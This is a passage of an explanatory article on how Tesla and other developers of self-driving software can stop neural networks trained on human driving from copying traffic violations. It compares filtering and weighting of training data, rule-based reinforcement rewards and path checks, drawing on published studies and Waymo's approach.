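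Tesla should also separate the results by software version. The release of version 12 created a rough natural experiment, because for several weeks in early 2024 some customers' cars had the network while others still used hand-written rules, often on the same roads. If cars with the network entered opposing lanes more often, learning from people would be a possible cause, but the increase could come from compounding error or a false cue as easily as from a copied habit.

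To distinguish these, Tesla would need to check what the system perceived each time. Suppose, using invented figures, that in 18 of the 30 cases above the software misread the car's red light as green or read another lane's signal instead. Those would be perception errors. In another 9, it correctly detected the red light but went anyway, at junctions where human drivers wait, which would be an error in choosing what to do. In the last 3, it detected the red light and turned right despite a sign forbidding it, at junctions where most customers do the same. Only these 3 would be good candidates for behavior copied from human drivers. Tesla should be able to produce the real figures.

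In an end-to-end network, the part that draws the traffic light on the screen may not be the part that decides when to go. The screen could correctly show red while the driving decision depended on something else, such as the movement of the car alongside. A record that the system detected a red light therefore wouldn't prove that the light influenced the decision. Tesla's engineers could check whether it did by replaying the recording with only the color of the light changed. If the planned path stayed the same, the light wasn't controlling the decision.

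NHTSA's request for the traffic signal that the software perceived applies only to crashes. These include the six red-light crashes in the opening summary, and Tesla was due to finish supplying its data and explanations for them by 17 April 2026. The agency may therefore already know whether the software had registered a red light when those cars drove into the intersection.

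## Whether good examples are enough or rules must be trained in

A company that trains a neural network on human driving has four main ways to stop the car from breaking traffic laws. It can filter unlawful clips out of the training data more strictly, give lawful clips more weight, or add reinforcement learning that penalizes violations. It can also leave the network unchanged and check each planned path against the law before the car follows it.

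All four need a way to tell lawful driving from unlawful driving. People can't judge millions of clips, let alone several planned paths a second, so software has to do most of the judging.

### Turning a law into a number

A stop sign is one of the easier cases. The car's lowest speed in the last few meters before the line must reach zero. Speed measurements are never exact, so a programmer might allow a tolerance of 0.1 meters per second and define a score:

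score = 0.1 − lowest speed before the line

A car that stops scores 0.1, and any positive score means the car obeyed the sign. A car that rolls through at 6 mph (2.7 meters per second) scores −2.6, and one that does so at 1 mph scores about −0.35.

*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) uses scores of this kind, which researchers call robustness. It expresses each rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, such as "at some moment before the line, the speed is zero" or "at every moment, the speed is below the limit."

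A graded score penalizes a slow roll less than a fast one, so the network can improve by slowing down. With a pass-or-fail score, a network that always rolls through gets the same penalty at any speed, so the score can't guide it toward stopping until it happens to stop. But a graded score also rates a 1 mph roll nearly as high as a full stop, so a network that gains something by keeping moving may learn to roll slowly instead of stopping. Adding a fixed penalty for anything short of a full stop would deal with this.

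The programmer also has to decide how close to the line a car must stop for the stop to count. If the limit is 30 meters, a car that stops behind another car and then rolls over the line will wrongly pass. A limit of 3 meters prevents this.

Tesla's engineers once used explicit calculations for a harder judgment, whether to stop for a yellow light. They changed how the car made that decision for the February 2023 recall, before version 12. According to NHTSA's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10*, the new code weighed the braking needed to stop, the time needed to enter and leave the intersection, and how far across it the car would get before the light turned red. A car 40 meters from the line at 40 mph would have to brake at 4 meters per second squared, which is uncomfortable. If it keeps going, it reaches the line in 2.2 seconds. With a four-second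 yellow, it can travel another 31 meters before the red, enough to clear most intersections, so it should go.

### Filtering and weighting the examples

A maker can use a test like the one for stop signs to filter its clips automatically and keep only the lawful ones. This directly addresses copied violations, but the test has to be very accurate when the violation is common. In the earlier example of 1,000 clips with 5 full stops, suppose the test wrongly passes one rolling stop in 100. It would keep the 5 full stops and about 10 rolling stops, so about two-thirds of the remaining clips would still show the violation.

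Weighting keeps all the clips but makes some count for more. A maker can weight whole clips or only the important moments within them. If a driver responds to a sign for 3 seconds of a 40-second clip, those seconds make up 7.5 percent of the clip's training signal. Counting them ten times raises their share to 45 percent. Weighting can also reduce mistakes such as following the car in the next lane instead of the network's own traffic signal, by giving more influence to the rare clips in which the two conflict. It takes little extra effort, but a network trained too heavily on stops may brake for signs that apply to another road.

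In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) tested filtering and weighting together in a simulator. They wrote working rules for 34 signs, based on the Russian traffic code, each with a program that detects violations. They placed the signs on street layouts from Moscow and built 29,000 scenarios, keeping 5,800 for testing. Some scenarios make breaking the rule advantageous, for example by putting a no-entry sign on the shortest route. A planner passes only if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination.

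Eight standard planners passed between 2.9 and 9.0 percent of the scenarios. One of them, PlanT 2.0, which Gerstenecker's team had found overtaking into oncoming traffic, passed 5.9 percent. These scores make all eight look worse than they are, because the standard planners had no direct access to the sign rules.

Smirnova's team produced better examples by adding hard limits to all eight planners, such as forced braking before a stop line, and having them drive the training scenarios. They kept only runs that reached the destination without breaking the rule, then chose up to two per scenario for speed and comfort, which left 36,828 runs. They gave PlanT 2.0 an input for signs and trained it to imitate most of these runs, with extra weight on the moments when a sign required a decision. They also showed it each scene from a position shifted by a meter and turned by 5 degrees, so it would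 learn to get back on course.

After this training, PlanT 2.0 passed 72.3 percent of the scenarios and broke the sign's rule in only 3.4 percent. In most of the remaining failures, it obeyed the sign but never reached its destination. When the researchers hid the signs' meaning from the trained planner on a sample of 580 scenarios, its pass rate fell from 72.8 to 15.4 percent, so it had learned to respond to the signs, not just to drive more carefully.

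This is good evidence that imitation can teach traffic law if the examples obey it, but weaker evidence for Tesla's view that lawful driving emerges from good human examples, because these examples came from programs with the rules written in. The planners also received the signs as data instead of detecting them in camera images, and most scenarios tested one rule at a time.

The benchmark also supports the objection that safety figures don't measure legality. Among the standard planners, the one that reached its destination most often (in 74 percent of runs) had the lowest pass rate.

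### Penalties for breaking the law

Reinforcement learning adjusts the network based on its own driving, whereas filtering and weighting change what it copies from human drivers. Reinforcement learning can therefore correct copied habits and some mistakes that no recorded driver made, if the simulator reproduces the situation and the reward covers the rule.

Waymo's *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) found that plain behavior cloning couldn't handle complex driving even with 30 million examples, and added penalties for undesirable events. A later Waymo paper, *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), combined imitation of more than 100,000 miles of city driving with reinforcement learning from simple rewards, which reduced failures in the most challenging scenarios by over 38 percent. Both papers aimed mainly at safety rather than obedience to traffic law.

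Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, built traffic law into the training reward. They started with Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model that takes in images and text. The model received a forward camera image, a navigation instruction, and readings such as the car's speed, and learned to output throttle, steering and a written explanation.

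The demonstrations came from CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. A program, not a person, drove through several simulated towns in clear and rainy weather, following a route and reacting to red lights and obstacles. The team used about 20,000 images to train the model to imitate this program, setting a fifth aside for validation.

The researchers then turned parts of the UK Highway Code into three checks:

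- **Safe speed:** The software works out a maximum speed for the road layout, for nearby road users, for the weather and for visibility. The car must not exceed the lowest of the four.
- **Following distance:** A basic stopping distance is multiplied by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, the road and the vehicle. The gap ahead must be at least that long.
- **Giving way:** When pedestrians or cyclists have priority in certain situations, such as at a zebra crossing, the car must begin to slow down.

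A second, unchanging vision model labels each image with facts such as "wet road" or "pedestrian crossing", and a logic program called PyReason uses the labels to select the checks that apply.

During reinforcement learning, the model proposes four actions for each image, and the software calculates where each would take the car a moment later. An action gets +1 for each applicable check it passes and −1 for each it fails. The software averages these scores, adds a small bonus based on the share of checks passed, and subtracts the squared difference between the action and the demonstrating program's. Training then favors the actions that scored best among the four.

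If speed were the only check that applied on an icy road, an action that copied the program's excessive throttle would score −1. An action that eased off by 0.3, on a throttle scale from 0 to 1, would lose 0.09 for departing from the demonstration but gain 1.05 for obeying the rule. The penalty for changing the throttle alone can never be large enough to make the unlawful action score better.

The researchers tested the models on about 3,600 other images and compared three versions of the reinforcement learning. The best one, Dr. GRPO, had these results:

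| Check | Passed after imitation | Passed after rule-guided training |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed: clear weather, wet roads, bends or pedestrians | 100% | 100% |
| Safe speed: poor visibility | 98.4% | 100% |
| Safe speed: icy roads | 43.6% | 100% |
| Following distance | 75–87%, depending on conditions | About 2–4 points higher |
| Giving way | 0% | 100% |
| All checks | 92.9% | 97.6% |

Dagda and colleagues attribute the 43.6 percent to demonstrations that "do not always comply with traffic rules". If they are right, the model learned to speed on ice by copying violations in a controlled setting, and penalties completely removed the behavior. The explanation is plausible, since a program that only follows a route at a set speed would not slow for ice. But they don't report how often the demonstrating program passed each check, which would show whether the explanation is correct. They also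 describe data from clear and rainy weather but don't mention ice. The vision model labeled the road conditions, so it may have mislabeled some wet roads as "icy".

To see what each rule contributed, the team retrained the best version three times, leaving one rule out of the reward each time. Removing the speed rule raised speed violations only from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, but it raised give-way violations from zero to 5.4 percent, almost as much as removing the give-way rule itself (6.1 percent). The three rules evidently overlap, probably because slowing down helps with all of them. The best version also braked more than the others, and the reward didn't include finishing the trip.

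This test was much easier than driving on a public road, because the model only predicted its next five actions from recorded images, and a bad action couldn't lead to a worse situation. The same checks that rewarded the model in training also graded it afterwards, so any error in them would count in its favor both times. The three checks don't cover opposing lanes, and they cover red lights only where pedestrians are crossing. The paper leaves open how well the results transfer to real roads. But the method ran on a single consumer graphics card, so a carmaker could easily afford to try it on a larger scale.

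The small gain in following distance may carry over better than the perfect scores. A safe gap depends on what the car ahead does next. In *TrafficSignBench*, the trained planner also had its lowest rate of obeying the rules, about 81 percent, at crosswalks and roundabouts, where it had to respond to other people.

Reinforcement learning is also harder than imitation learning. *Raw2Drive* (Yang, Jia and colleagues) calls its use for end-to-end driving an open problem because it is difficult to train end-to-end networks this way. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys about 100 papers that used the CARLA driving simulator and lists persistent problems, including rewards that come too rarely to learn from, differences between the simulator and real roads, and a lack of safety guarantees.

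### Checking the planned path

A carmaker can also leave a learned violation in the network and stop the car from acting on it. Before the car carries out a plan, separate software checks whether the planned path and speed are legal. If they aren't, the car follows the next-best plan or slows down.

In Waymo's driverless cars, a separate layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop", according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The layer uses AI, so it isn't simply a list of written rules. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the layer is needed because even the best AI models still hallucinate, and a car can't start over when that happens.

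Waymo also uses rules and rewards in training. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in a simulator and a "Critic", a model that looks for bad driving, including violations of traffic law, both in simulation and on the road. When the Critic flags a car's behavior, Waymo generates a better alternative and trains on that. The company used to rely heavily on recordings of skilled human drivers, but it now has far more miles of driverless driving than of those recordings. Its cars therefore have less opportunity to pick up human habits, though training could reinforce the cars' own bad habits if the Critic missed them.

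Waymo competes with Tesla and hasn't published how often the layer rejects a path or lets a violation through. Any such check depends on explicit facts, such as which light governs which lane. Waymo's design addresses this weakness by having its main model output objects and road layout in a form that other software can verify. A single network that turns video directly into a path doesn't have to produce such output.

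A check catches both violations copied from human drivers and those made by mistake, as long as it doesn't make the same mistake as the planner. Suppose a planner chooses an unlawful path once in 10,000 intersections and the check misses one in 100 of these. If their errors are independent, a violation gets through once in a million intersections. If half of the planner's errors come from misreading a light, and the check relies on the same reading, a violation gets through about once in 20,000 intersections.

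A rule check can also reject lawful paths. At ten checks a second, one false alarm per 100,000 checks would interrupt the car about once every three hours. If the car responds by stopping in moving traffic, it creates a new hazard.

Smirnova and colleagues provide a rough comparison between controlling a planner from outside and retraining it. The original PlanT 2.0 passed 67.3 percent of the scenarios with hard limits added, and the retrained version passed 72.3 percent. The limits worked better for giving way (83 percent against 57), while retraining worked better for choosing a legal route (58 percent against 39). The retrained planner also collided less than half as often. However, the limits took the rule directly from the simulator, and a real car would have to detect it first.

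A rule check can also come too late. Huang and colleagues give the example of a car overtaking a long truck as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. If the planner plans only two seconds ahead, every path it considers is legal until the car has almost reached the sign, when it can no longer get back into its lane. They train a network to estimate how well the car will obey the rule later on, and include that estimate in each candidate path's score. Ordinary planning software still generates the paths and rules out collisions.

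The researchers trained the network separately on three German motorway rules. The car had to keep a safe distance, not drive faster than traffic on its left, and stay in the right lane at a no-overtaking sign. The reward combined the robustness score, weighted 10, with progress toward the destination, weighted 8. The traffic came from 100 scenes in the highD drone recordings, and the researchers added the signs.

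A planner that used only the immediate rule score began to avoid the left lane at about 250 meters when the sign was at the 300-meter mark. The trained network began at about 230 meters, and earlier still for a car farther to the left. At 25 meters per second, the extra 20 meters give the car another 0.8 seconds to move over. The network learned the safe-distance rule well, but its estimates for the rule about traffic on the left remained unstable. Huang's team presents the results mainly as maps of where the network predicts trouble and doesn't count violations, so the method's effect on actual lawbreaking is unknown.

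### Exceptions that are hard to write down

Suppose a delivery van blocks a lane beside a double yellow line. Many US states let a driver cross the center line to get around an obstruction after yielding to oncoming traffic. Part of this rule is easy to formalize. If the maneuver takes five seconds and covers 25 meters, an oncoming car at 30 mph will travel 67 meters in that time, so the driver needs a clear view of at least 92 meters.

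Defining "obstruction" is much harder. A parked van and the last car in a queue at a red light are both stationary vehicles in the lane. A car allowed to pull out after 10 seconds will overtake queues, but one that has to wait 90 seconds will hold up everyone behind a parked van. A programmer can add conditions about hazard lights, brake lights and traffic signals ahead, but the car may misjudge any of them.

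Ranking the rules helps when two of them conflict. Huang and colleagues rank safe distance first, the no-overtaking sign second and the speed of traffic on the left last, so the car may break a lower rule to obey a higher one. But a ranking alone gives poor results with the van. If staying behind the double line always outranks making progress, the car waits until the van leaves, while the reverse ranking lets it cross to avoid any delay, however short. The car needs some measure of how much delay justifies crossing, which traffic law doesn't supply.

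A police officer directing traffic can override the signals. If the officer waves the car through a red light, a simple rule check would reject the only lawful action. The software has to recognize the officer and work out what the gesture means and whether it is meant for this car. It also has to ignore a pedestrian who waves the car on, since a pedestrian can't override a red light.

Waymo uses a vision-language model for such scenes, trained with Google's Gemini to connect images with general knowledge. It provides hints about what is happening, but is too slow to control the car directly. These hints only help if the rule check allows exceptions based on them, so a wrong hint could disable the check when it is most needed.

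### The case against hard rules

Tesla sees cases like these as a reason to avoid written rules. In a post that *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* reproduces, Elluswamy writes, "Codifying human values is incredibly difficult. It is easier to learn them from data." He calls the choice between driving through a puddle and entering an empty oncoming lane one of the "mini-trolley problems" that cars constantly face, according to Teslarati, and says robots trained on human data learn values "aligned with what humans value".

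In its European dossier, Tesla also complains that fixed limits prevent the system from taking "intuitive and safe actions". One exemption it requests would lift a cap on sideways acceleration. By Tesla's figures, cars on FSD reach a sideways acceleration of 3 meters per second squared 55 to 75 percent less often than Teslas that people drive with the usual safety features on. A system can be gentler than people on average and still occasionally need to exceed a limit, perhaps to swerve around a child.

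The engineering record also supports Tesla, because years of work on hand-written rules still led to the 2023 recall. Even Waymo prefers to let data "rather than brittle human priors" determine what matters in a scene. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* describes a driver-assistance policy, tested on real roads, that learned to drive without hand-coded driving rules.

But people don't always act on their values. Many drivers who roll through stop signs would want their children's school bus to stop, but a network trained on their driving learns only to roll through. The difficult exceptions also concern a small number of rules. Drivers have no good reason to pull away from a red light and go straight across traffic, or to turn the wrong way into a one-way street, unless an officer or an emergency requires it. A maker can enforce rules like these strictly and leave situations involving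 puddles and delivery vans to learned judgment.

Rules also don't have to be absolute. In the study by Dagda and colleagues, the law is one part of the reward used in training, and the finished model drives without consulting a rulebook. A penalty can discourage crossing a double line but still allow it when the lane is blocked. Someone has to choose the size of that penalty, so this approach still codifies human values, which Elluswamy hopes to avoid. But Tesla makes similar choices when it grades a clip as good driving or sets a reward for comfort, and regulators can at least inspect a written penalty.

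Retraining alone can't guarantee that a car will always obey the law, so a strict check makes most sense for the few violations that are both dangerous and clearly defined. Rewards suit the larger number of rules that have exceptions. Filtering and weighting training examples help with common, easily measured habits such as the rolling stop, but neither will enable a car to detect a hidden sign.

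### Which remedies Tesla uses

Tesla says it selects clips of good driving, uses reinforcement learning and has specially trained the car to stop at stop signs. It hasn't disclosed whether it screens clips for other violations, gives lawful clips extra weight or penalizes breaches of traffic law in general.

Tesla's release notes often list improvements in driving behavior without explaining how Tesla made them. Version 14 added "handling to pull over or yield for emergency vehicles", according to Electrek (2025). Every US state legally requires drivers to do this. The June 2026 release "mitigated" minor tailgating, according to Tessie. Tesla could have made either change with new training clips, new rewards or hand-written code.

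No public evidence shows that Tesla checks each planned path against traffic law as a whole, and Musk's claim that version 12 had almost no hand-written driving code suggests that it didn't in 2023. But Tesla does limit some behavior. Its cars in Finland couldn't exceed the national maximum of 120 km/h with the system on, and in Europe the system can't exceed the detected limit by more than 10 percent. A speed cap is a simple check because the software only has to compare two numbers. The software would also have to identify which signal applies to the car to block a red-light violation.
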